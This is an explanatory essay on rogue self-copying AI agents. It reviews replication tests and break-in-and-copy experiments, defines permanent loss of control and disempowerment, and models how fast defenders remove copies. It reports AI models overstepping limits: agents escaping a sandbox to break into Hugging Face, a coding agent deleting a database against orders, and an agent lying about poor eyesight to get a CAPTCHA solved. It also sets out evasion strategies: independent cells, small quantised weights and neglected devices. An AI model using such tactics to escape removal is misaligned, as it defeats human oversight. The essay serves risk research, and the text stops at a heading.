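# From survival to disempowerment: what an AI would need beyond self-replication to take control permanently

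## What a rogue, self-copying AI agent is

A rogue, self-copying AI agent is an AI program that no person or organisation controls and that sets up working copies of itself without human help. Researchers began publishing tests for the copying ability in 2023. They worried that once an agent's copies run on many machines in many places, nobody can stop it by switching off one of them. An agent that fully fits this description is still hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of rogue activity and holds that two have already happened: breaking into other people's computers, and breaking out of the closed environment in which a developer keeps a system. The other two, full escape and what Sourbut calls insider infiltration, had not happened by October 2026.

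People who study the subject disagree widely about how bad such an agent would be. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement of *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests from 2025, describes outcomes ranging from a minor annoyance, like an unusually stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that reliable replication could lead to a permanent loss of human control, because monitoring a model's traffic and shutting down servers would stop working. The severity depends on what the agent can do besides copy itself.

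### Models, weights, harnesses and agents

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn text or other data into an output. What it learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that set how strongly each part of its network affects the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, and adds that users can then modify it without restriction.

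A model on its own cannot open a file or pay a bill. To do either, it needs a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. This is the software that gives the model tools, memory and standing instructions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI that improves itself, counts every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output as part of the harness, including the code that passes the model's requests to a tool and returns the result.

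An agent is a model running in a harness. Casper and colleagues reserve the word for an AI that can plan towards goals, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, use websites or hand work to other agents. The harness can run on a cheap rented server while the model's weights stay in a company's data centre on another continent, with text passing between them.

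People use the word "rogue" for almost any AI misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people called these agents rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do, in a sandbox with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the break-in on negligence.

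For the question of who holds power, a rogue agent is usefully defined as one that no person or organisation controls. The Hugging Face agents were not rogue by this definition, regardless of their conduct, because they were OpenAI's models and OpenAI could turn them off. An agent that a criminal still directs is not rogue either, but it becomes rogue if the criminal loses the ability to stop it.

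Copying itself does not make an agent rogue. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), the blogger eggsyntax describes a harmless case in which Alice tells her agent to set up a copy of itself on a rented server, goes to bed, and wakes up with two agents that are both still hers.

### Four abilities in one phrase

This ability is usually called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) introduced the term for a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, making copies, and adapting to new challenges outside the laboratory. The cluster contains at least four abilities, and an agent can be good at one and hopeless at another, though later discussion often treats them as a single ability that an AI either has or lacks.

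**Obtaining resources.** Computing power costs money, so an agent has to keep earning, stealing or otherwise obtaining enough to cover its running costs. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* (2023), a follow-up sketch by a researcher at ARC Evals, the testing group behind the 2023 report, requires more than this. The agent must make more money than it spends on upkeep, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime, and turn the surplus into more computing power.

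To make a working copy of itself, an agent has to do more than move files. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that must reach the new machine: the weights, the harness and the prompt, which is the text that tells the agent what to do. The paper counts a copy as successful only if it answers requests. It separately scores whether the copy can make another copy, which is a harder test.

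The AI Security Institute calls avoiding removal "persistence", by which it means keeping access to computers and staying out of human control for extended periods. An agent that copies itself well may still be removed within hours if it leaves an obvious trail.

A long-lived agent would need to adapt as the world changes. The ARC Evals sketch gives examples: a website the agent relied on closes down, Google changes the puzzles that separate people from bots, or a competitor moves into the agent's line of business. An agent that couldn't work around such changes would presumably stop running eventually, even if nobody was trying to shut it down.

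Researchers divide this cluster of abilities differently. *RepliBench* splits the copying step into obtaining the weights and installing them somewhere, and has no separate heading for adaptation. According to the institute, a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but success at every component does not show that a model could combine them. The models it tested in 2025 were strong at using computing providers' websites but failed completely at passing an identity check, a difference that a single label would hide.

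Air and colleagues distinguish propensity (whether a system seeks to replicate) from capability (whether it would succeed). Their experiments measure only capability. The agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to.

### Copying weights or copying text

"Self-copying" can mean two different things. A weight-copying agent copies all of itself, including its weights, the numbers that make up its model. A text-copying agent copies only its instructions and memory, installs a harness that anyone can download, and keeps using a model that runs on a company's servers.

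Text-copying agents became a practical possibility with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that spread very quickly in early 2026. According to eggsyntax, the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. A large model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, uploading that terabyte would take more than nine days, while a megabyte of text, a generous allowance for an agent with a long history, would take about a second.

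Text-copying agents are easier to make partly because of size and partly because of access. An agent running on a company's private model can read and copy its own instruction files at any time, but to copy the weights it would first have to get them out of the company, past safeguards that some developers have put in place to stop this. In eggsyntax's judgement, current models could easily carry out the remaining steps of renting a server and starting the harness. It is less certain that they could find the money.

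The same arrangement makes a text-copying agent easier to shut off. Every step it takes requires a call to somebody else's model, so the company running that model can stop every copy that depends on it at once by refusing the calls. Hosting firms and payment services can act against both kinds of agent, but only the text-copying kind also depends on a model provider. This weakness may not last, because such an agent can switch providers, disguise its requests, or move to an open-weight model once those are good enough for long tasks. As that happens, eggsyntax expects the difference between the two kinds to blur.

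A weight-copying agent has no provider that could refuse it service. Air and colleagues point out that once the transfer is complete, each copy runs its model locally and needs only a powerful machine with electricity. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), security specialists said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. This objection is fair for the largest models but weaker for small ones. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Air and colleagues had one of that size copy itself along a chain of deliberately vulnerable machines on three continents in under three hours.

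Some cases fit neither description. When Air and colleagues ran the same experiment with Claude and GPT models, the agents couldn't access their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to install instead. The "copy" was a different model with a similar job. Whether that counts as self-replication is partly a matter of definition, and it makes little difference to anyone trying to remove the new model.

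Both kinds of agent can be compared to the computer worm, a much older kind of malicious program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But an ordinary worm carries a fixed list of software flaws that its author chose in advance, and it cannot look for another way in. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread.

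Measured against the four abilities, a conventional worm copies itself very well and pays for nothing because it runs on its victims' machines. It may persist for years on neglected systems, but it does not adapt. Guan and colleagues built a worm that does adapt and is effectively a weight-copying agent. In an isolated network, it runs an open-weight model on the machines it has taken over and works out a new attack for each target, so patching one vulnerability still leaves it other ways in.

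Worms have also been replicating without permission for decades, at great expense to others, and none has gained the power to govern. This shows that software can spread without gaining that power, but the precedent settles little about an AI agent, because the agent can reason.

### Where the tests came from

ARC Evals, which later became METR, published the 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues as its first public report on the subject. ARC Evals had partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models, and it presented the study as a pilot for the testing that safe development would need. The researchers built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave each twelve tasks related to replication and adaptation.

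Four agents tried twelve tasks and succeeded in nine of the 48 agent-task pairings. All four failed on the same eight tasks. The successes were on easier tasks, though the agents made some partial progress on harder ones. Grey and Segerie write that in the 2023 evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude, agents could navigate websites to acquire computing power and set up a basic server for a model. One persuaded a human to solve a bot-detection puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

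Kinniment and colleagues warned that, despite the low scores, their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models. The scores no longer reflect what AI can do, since agents in the 2026 experiments performed far better. The paper's method, which breaks a frightening scenario into tasks and tests which ones an agent can finish, has lasted better.

The ARC Evals sketch that followed tried to define how much capability would be worrying. In its scenario, an agent in an unmonitored data centre already has internet access, some money, and its own weights and harness. The agent crosses the threshold if it can fund and create replicas and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". The author listed tasks that nearly any agent past the threshold should manage, such as opening a cloud account and repairing a faulty software installation. A harder list included building a booking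 website for a client who would pay about $2,000. The author thought even a perfect score on the easier list would be far from sufficient.

The sketch is explicitly rough and acknowledges what laboratory tests leave out. An agent has to go from one copy to a few, and the evaluator assumes that a few could become many. The agent also has to appear able to withstand attempts to remove it, but nobody actually tries to remove it. Conditions generally favour the agent wherever a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical. The author chose these assumptions deliberately, so that the test would err towards raising the alarm too early. An agent that passes might therefore not survive in the real world, and there is still disagreement about how developers and governments should respond to a pass.

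### A year in hiding

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technology, described to Gulf News how a rogue AI agent might begin. The agent would arrange to run on hardware outside its developer's reach, either paying for the service or using machines without their owners' knowledge. Nobody could then unplug it. Suppose it survives this way for a year, earning enough to pay for its hardware, replacing the copies it loses, and adapting to changes around it, while investigators search for it and fail.

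That would be an extraordinary event, and every one of the four abilities would have played a part in it. If those abilities are all the agent has, though, there is a great deal it still cannot do:

- It cannot outgrow the AI systems that people control. It pays for some servers, while companies fill data centres and train better models.
- It cannot improve itself fast enough to keep up with those models, some of which people may use to search for it.
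- It cannot carry out a plan over many months once capable opponents know about the plan and push back. Hiding has spared it that test.
- It cannot make a large number of scattered copies work towards one end.
- It cannot get governments, armies or voters to do as it needs. It has customers, at most.
- It cannot keep its own machines running. People generate the electricity, repair the cooling and make the chips, and if they stopped, so would the agent.

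Such an agent also cannot stop people from passing laws, electing governments or building other AI. Even if people failed to remove it, they would still decide their own future. The questions are which additional abilities an AI would need to take that control away permanently, and how many of them AI systems already have.

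## What would make a loss of control permanent

Researchers and officials use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on how autonomous agents fail, defines an agent as out of control once it takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops the change. Deleting one file against instructions could qualify. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, uses a stricter definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, under which humans must be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Neither definition requires the situation to last.

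The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A society can still recover when regaining control is extremely costly, so only the "impossible" case is permanent. In that case, people cannot direct or stop AI systems that matter to their future and have no realistic way to regain that power.

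Permanence is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a society which has not recovered by a given date may still recover later, so a claim of permanence needs an explanation of why the ways back would stay closed. They keep two quantities apart. One, H, is how much influence people have now, from 0 to 1. The other, Q, is the probability that people keep or restore their influence, given that some hazardous process F involving AI takes place. The probability of permanent loss is then:

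P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q

An occupied country might have a low H and a high Q, because its people have little say today but good prospects of liberation. A rich society that hands more and more decisions to machines might have a high H and a low Q. There is no agreed way to measure either number, but the distinction keeps us from mistaking a temporary loss of control for a permanent one.

### Active and passive loss, and the abilities involved

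Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people come to rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they can no longer steer it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe how this could happen: competition and trust lead organisations to delegate, the decisions become too complex or opaque to check, and effective intervention stops being practical. No AI has to escape or copy itself. A rogue, self-copying agent would belong to the active form, which is the one the 2026 report concentrates on. Its table of relevant abilities has seven entries:

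| Ability | What it means |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks, using many tools, and reaching short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including about the system's own objectives and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
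| Situational awareness | Obtaining and using information about itself, how people can modify it, or its surroundings, such as whether it is under test |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe certain things |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances |

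Replication is one of seven entries in the table, which is explicitly incomplete. The table omits self-improvement, coordination among copies and control of physical machinery, all of which an AI that had evaded shutdown for a year would also lack. Bengio and colleagues state that experts disagree on which combination of abilities would be enough, and at what level. A system would have to use several of these abilities together, in sequence and over long periods, while people tried to stop it.

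To take control permanently, an AI would need the relevant abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot does not.

### Grading by severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to replace a single definition with degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They graded these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from causing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. The result is three categories:

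- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent wiped a company's database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
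- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in damage, which comes from a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict, and all four strict ones end in extinction. To plot them, Stix and colleagues converted dollars into a score:

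score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of one dollar scores 0, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and $550 trillion scores 100.

This is a sensible way to rank disasters for emergency planners, but it cannot identify the point at which people lose power for good. Both scores come from the same dollar estimate, so every scenario falls on the diagonal of the graph. The graph therefore has no place for a very persistent but mild event, such as an agent that hides for a year while doing freelance work. Persistence also covers only whether people can stop the damage from spreading, which the paper compares to stopping a row of dominoes from falling. It does not cover whether they can repair the damage afterward.

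Stix and colleagues also exclude disempowerment from their scope because it is too uncertain. A population that stayed rich while losing all say over its future could score close to zero on a measure of economic damage.

### Whose control, and over what

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless of what anyone does.

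By this definition, control is about what people can do, and an obedient machine is at most a means to it. People could lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gained it. They could also keep control of what they care about even if there were a machine they could not command.

The paper examines control at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. A loss of control at one scale may or may not spread to a larger one. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg ruptured five and the ship sank. Similarly, a developer whose agent escapes has lost control of one system, and anyone who argues that the escape ends in disempowerment has to explain how the loss spreads from the developer to everyone else.

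Humanity is the hardest of the three to assess because it has no central authority. Chin and colleagues treat humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This capacity can be weak and unequal and still be worth something, so people may have it even though wars and markets produce outcomes that nobody chose. Sienicki and Sienicki require institutions through which people can, in practice, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, but they do not require people to supervise every action or understand every machine.

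They leave open how widely people must share this influence. A dictator with obedient AI might permanently shut everyone else out of power. That would be a catastrophe, but it falls outside the 2026 report's definition because somebody would still control the AI.

### Three claims about a rogue agent

The argument that replication leads to permanent loss of control contains three claims that need separate evidence:

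- People cannot remove the agent.
- People cannot limit what it does.
- People cannot regain the power to decide.

Removal fails if one working copy survives anywhere, but people can limit an agent without knowing where it is. Banks can refuse its payments, companies can repair the software flaws it exploits, and governments can keep weapons and power stations off networks it could reach. The power to decide rests on things like courts, elections, armies, energy supplies and the ability to build replacements. Copies could sit on a thousand neglected servers without affecting any of these. Even if nobody could ever delete the last copy, it would not follow that people could no longer limit the agent or had lost the power to decide.

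A failure to limit the agent may be temporary, since people might lose to it for ten years and then develop better defences. Loss of control can also be permanent even if the agent can be removed. In the passive form, people might be able to switch off any particular machine but still be unable to manage without the machines as a whole.

### Five hard cases

A botnet is a network of infected computers that takes instructions from a criminal. If police seize the servers that issue the instructions, many of the computers may still stay infected for years because their owners never clean them. Defenders have then limited the botnet without eliminating it, since the infected computers no longer receive instructions.

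An AI agent that people cannot eradicate could do serious and lasting harm without governing anyone, as influenza does. Influenza circulates permanently in the population and kills hundreds of thousands of people in most years. Vaccines limit it only in part, and nobody expects to eradicate it soon. But people still choose how much to spend on vaccines and when to close schools, and they can revise those choices the next winter.

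Unlike viruses, insurgents can plan, but even for them survival does not always lead to power. The FARC guerrillas fought the Colombian state for more than fifty years and held territory for much of that time, while Colombians went on electing presidents. The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan in 2001, outlasted a twenty-year foreign military presence and retook Kabul in 2021. Their return is the best reason to take seriously an agent that cannot be removed, even while it is weak. But survival gave the Taliban time, and they were able to use it because they also had fighters, money, territory and local support.

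Suppose next that an AI runs a country's electricity grid, follows every instruction, and can veto its own shutdown. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix and colleagues quote, would cover this, because it describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Whether the loss is permanent depends on whether engineers can build a second grid and move customers to it. That would be slow and expensive, but it would let people regain control unless the AI could block the second grid too. Although the veto applies only to shutdown, it weakens every other instruction, because people can no longer use the threat of shutdown to enforce them and the AI obeys only as long as it chooses to.

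The last case is an AI that governs well but that nobody can dismiss. Citizens are healthy and prosperous, the laws are the ones they would have voted for, and there is no economic damage to measure. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, the people appear to be achieving their goals. But control also includes being able to reset those goals, and here people can change course only when the AI agrees. They are permanently disempowered, even if life is pleasant, because their descendants would have no recourse if they wanted something the AI refused.

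One can argue that losing control to an AI would be worthwhile, and Chin and colleagues discuss philosophers who doubt that more human control over AI is always better. Even if they are right, the citizens have still lost control. That loss is hard to notice because, as long as the AI and the citizens want the same things, life under a ruler they cannot dismiss looks just like life under one they have chosen to keep.

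### Disempowerment without extinction

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as one example of permanent disempowerment. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, discusses three other mechanisms, which Chin and colleagues summarise. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to obtain desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. None of the three requires anyone to die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme outcome in which AI provides most economic value and does most of the work of government, the state has abandoned human interests, and citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy.

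Disempowerment does not require a sudden disaster either. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of a permanent outcome into two parts:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E means extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, and C means a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. An estimate that considers only catastrophes in effect sets the probability of E without C to zero, although gradual disempowerment could happen that way.

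Disempowerment would take less destruction than extinction, but it is not necessarily easier for an AI to make permanent. Extinction would be hard to complete because people live all over the planet and some might survive almost anything. Once it was complete, though, no one would be left to resist. Living people can strike, rebel, build rival machines or wait for the AI to fail, and their grandchildren can try again, so an AI that ruled over survivors would have to keep blocking every such attempt.

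## Surviving and copying, and whether people could remove the copies

How hard it would be to remove a rogue agent depends on how well it copies itself and what kinds of machines it can run on. Researchers have tested both, always in conditions easier than the open internet. In early 2025, the best agents failed at important steps. By late 2026, agents had completed every step on machines that researchers had deliberately made vulnerable.

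### The steps one at a time

*RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's test set, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built it and tested five frontier models on it. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that the models succeeded at many of the components of replication and were improving rapidly. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks.

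Those scores count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. That is reasonable for renting a server, where a failure wastes a few minutes, but too generous for smuggling weights out of a guarded network, where the first failure may alert the guards.

Success on the whole sequence is also hard to predict from scores on separate steps. If replication takes five steps and an agent has an independent 80% chance of completing each, it will complete all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, and one that loses track of a long job will do worse.

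A low score on one step may not matter if the agent can avoid that step. The identity checks that blocked the models of 2025 do not stop an agent that breaks into other people's machines, because it needs no account or money. The main experiments of 2026 tested this route.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, at the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research, measured how often an agent completes the sequence from break-in to working copy. Each target machine ran a web application with one of four types of security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login credentials, and get a copy running on the target. Success rates varied widely:

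| Model directing the attack | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The Qwen model with 27 billion weights ran on a single data-centre chip and did better than an earlier-generation Qwen model with 122 billion. Such improvement in small models matters because a rogue agent would prefer them, since more machines can run them.

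Even a 33% success rate may be enough for software that can try again elsewhere. With four independent targets, it would have about an 80% chance of making at least one copy. The failed attempts would still leave traces, though, and the experiment had no defenders looking for them.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, raised this objection and others in remarks to *The Guardian* that Futurism reported. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and noted that the researchers had planted the flaws for the agents to find. O'Reilly said the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. In O'Reilly's view, the new element was that the program copying itself was a locally run language model.

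The point about planted flaws is correct. The percentages measure how often an agent succeeds against a machine with a certain kind of flaw, not how many machines on the internet have one. But they don't show that AI agents can break in only where someone has planted a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face.

O'Reilly also raised the common objection that weights are easy to notice when they are transferred, citing 100 gigabytes for every new host. This applies less to small models, which engineers can shrink further by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, roughly the size of a long film in high definition. Few households would notice a download of that size, and hardly any monitor their networks.

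Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, described the Palisade agent to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". That description is fair but not very reassuring, since defenders have contained worms partly because worms cannot plan.

### Television boxes and other cheap devices

The copies in the Palisade experiments needed powerful machines, most of which sit in data centres with owners who look after them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across ordinary internet-connected devices instead, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

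In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware that nobody had prepared for it. It succeeded on eight. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the nine included Apple computers, ordinary servers, a gaming PC and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. A conventional worm has to carry code written in advance for each type of machine, so an agent that can work out how to use an unfamiliar type can run on more machines.

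Another experiment tested how little hardware a model could run on. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, networked them, and split a model with 26 billion weights across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word) per second, or around 1,000 words an hour.

An agent has to write a lot of text to install software, read the error messages and try again. Zhou and Freeman estimated that, at the speed of the boxes, setting up a model on a new machine would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the model with 26 billion weights. A conventional worm can do its work within seconds of arriving, as Tom's Hardware points out, if the machine is the type its author expected.

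The third experiment tested whether an agent could spread between devices. The agent started on one of eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices and was told to reach the others. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four out of five trials and seven in the remaining trial. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

This result is limited because GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices it was taking over. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it worked from a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Defenders who found that server could have stopped the spread by switching it off. The researchers had also left a maintenance connection on every device open without a password. For that reason, they treat the results as an upper bound and write, "We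 don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

The models that can reliably complete the sequence are therefore too big for cheap devices, and the smaller ones that fit make too many mistakes. Small models could ask a larger one for help during the test, but did not manage to do so usefully. Saxton, a blogger who writes about AI security, found the same kind of unreliability at home with a still smaller model of 1 billion weights. The model had a list of three household devices it was allowed to control, but it reported switching on a garage light that did not exist.

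Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. They measured how fast small models' scores had been rising on a general index of AI ability, and projected that a model with 30 billion weights or fewer would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. The projection assumes that a model with GLM-5.2's general score would also match its skill at replication. If the projection and this assumption are right, small models will be able to complete the simplified test, but they would still have to get past passwords, updates and people trying to remove them.

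The study also contains some evidence about adaptation. When new copies of an agent received records of what earlier copies had done, their success rate on the tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian news report. The improvement came from text alone, without retraining the model, and text takes little storage and is quick to send.

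If that works outside the laboratory, an obstacle that stops one copy might not stop the next. But defenders who captured a copy could read its notes and learn which methods the others were using.

### Why reviewers still call the evidence speculative

In a 2026 review of 19 studies, Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated autonomous replication "speculative", situational awareness "weakly implausible", and the other six "weakly plausible". The grade for replication needs some explanation, because the review appeared after several of the experiments above.

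Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the ability it set out to measure, whether it covered all of that ability, and whether its findings would hold in the real world. They assessed only two studies of replication. They counted one, *RepliBench*, as evidence against models having the ability, because the models it tested fell short. In the other, 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

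Both studies measured replication reasonably well, but their coverage and realism called for caution. They received identical scores and reached opposite conclusions, so the reviewers' rules required the label "speculative". The same label would have applied if both studies had been badly designed, so it can mislead readers on its own.

The studies may also disagree less than the scoring implies. An agent could copy its files on a machine it can freely access and still fail to rent a server under a false identity. Uuk and colleagues describe the studies as complementary, because one tested many separate tasks and the other tested fewer but more complete scenarios. Neither showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while finding its own resources and avoiding detection.

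The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and covered AI systems available up to the middle of that year. The grade therefore does not account for the experiments by Air, Guan, Zhou and their respective colleagues. Under the review's rules, a couple more positive studies of similar quality would probably raise the grade to "weakly plausible".

It would be difficult to raise the grade much further. A stronger grade requires good scores on most of the three measures, and the most realistic test of a rogue replicator would be to release one. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that responsible researchers may never be able to produce highly realistic evidence for the most dangerous abilities. Anyone who waits for such evidence before taking replication seriously may not get it until a rogue AI is already replicating.

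### Whether one surviving copy is enough

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told *The Guardian* that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. No experiment has tested this prediction. The chains of copies in Palisade's study were short, and nobody tried to remove the copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned more cautiously that the risks from replication may be especially hard to reverse.

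The argument for irreversibility is that defenders have to find every copy, because any one that survives can start again. This is the main reason to fear, as Grey and Segerie do, that shutting down servers would no longer work. Even excellent defenders would struggle to remove a large number of copies in one sweep. If they have a 99.9% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, their chance of finding them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

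But defenders can remove copies over time rather than in one sweep. The outcome then depends on whether they remove copies faster than new ones appear, which biologists model with a birth–death process. Let b be the average number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and let d be the daily rate at which defenders remove each copy, so that a copy lasts 1/d days on average. If d is at least as large as b, the population eventually dies out, even if defenders never know where all the copies are.

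If b is larger than d, the survivors may still die out by bad luck before they multiply. Starting from n surviving copies, the probability of this is:

P(extinction) = (d/b)ⁿ

Suppose each copy makes a new one every five days on average, and defenders take ten days on average to remove a copy. Then b is 0.2 and d is 0.1 per day, and a single surviving copy and its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out. If ten copies survive, the chance that they and all their descendants die out is about 0.1%. So one surviving copy is sometimes enough and ten nearly always are, but only where the agent can copy itself faster than people remove it.

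How quickly a copy is removed depends heavily on who owns the machine. A bank with a security team might find an intruder within hours or days, which would be fast enough to outpace an agent that needs one to six days to set up each new copy. The owner of an infected television box might never notice. Many such boxes come from manufacturers that stopped issuing updates long ago, or never issued any.

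The model also gives every copy the same risk of removal, but a copy stored on a disconnected drive faces almost none. This inactive copy could restart a population years later if someone plugged the drive in and its old methods of entering machines still worked. Defenders could not rule this out by watching the internet, so they could only reduce the number of machines a revived copy could enter.

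### Many separate cells

A capable agent could make its copies harder to remove by dividing them into dozens or hundreds of cells that use different hosting companies and payment methods. If the cells held no information about one another, investigators who broke up one would find nothing in its files that led to the rest. Criminal hacking groups and insurgencies organise themselves similarly, and governments have found them very difficult to eliminate completely.

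If the defenders have a 95% chance of eliminating each cell and there are 100 cells, their chance of eliminating all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

That figure depends on the cells being independent, and copies of one model are not. They have the same weights, so they will tend to pick the same kinds of hiding place, write similar code and make the same mistakes. Once investigators know one cell's habits, they can search for those habits everywhere. Members of a human group naturally differ in their habits, but the agent would have to make its cells behave differently on purpose, and keep doing so for years, to avoid this problem.

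Denying an agent all hardware also looks unrealistic. Shops around the world sell gaming computers that can run a small model, and some companies rent out powerful chips without checking who the customer is. Governments could tighten the rules, but a few lax countries would be enough to give the agent somewhere to run.

Limiting how much computing power an agent gets is much more practical. Large purchases are visible, data centres use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the best chips. An agent that expands will also leave more payments, accounts and network traffic for investigators to find. This gives it a reason to stay small, and a population that must stay small to survive is less of a threat than one that can grow without being discovered.

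### The machines worth having

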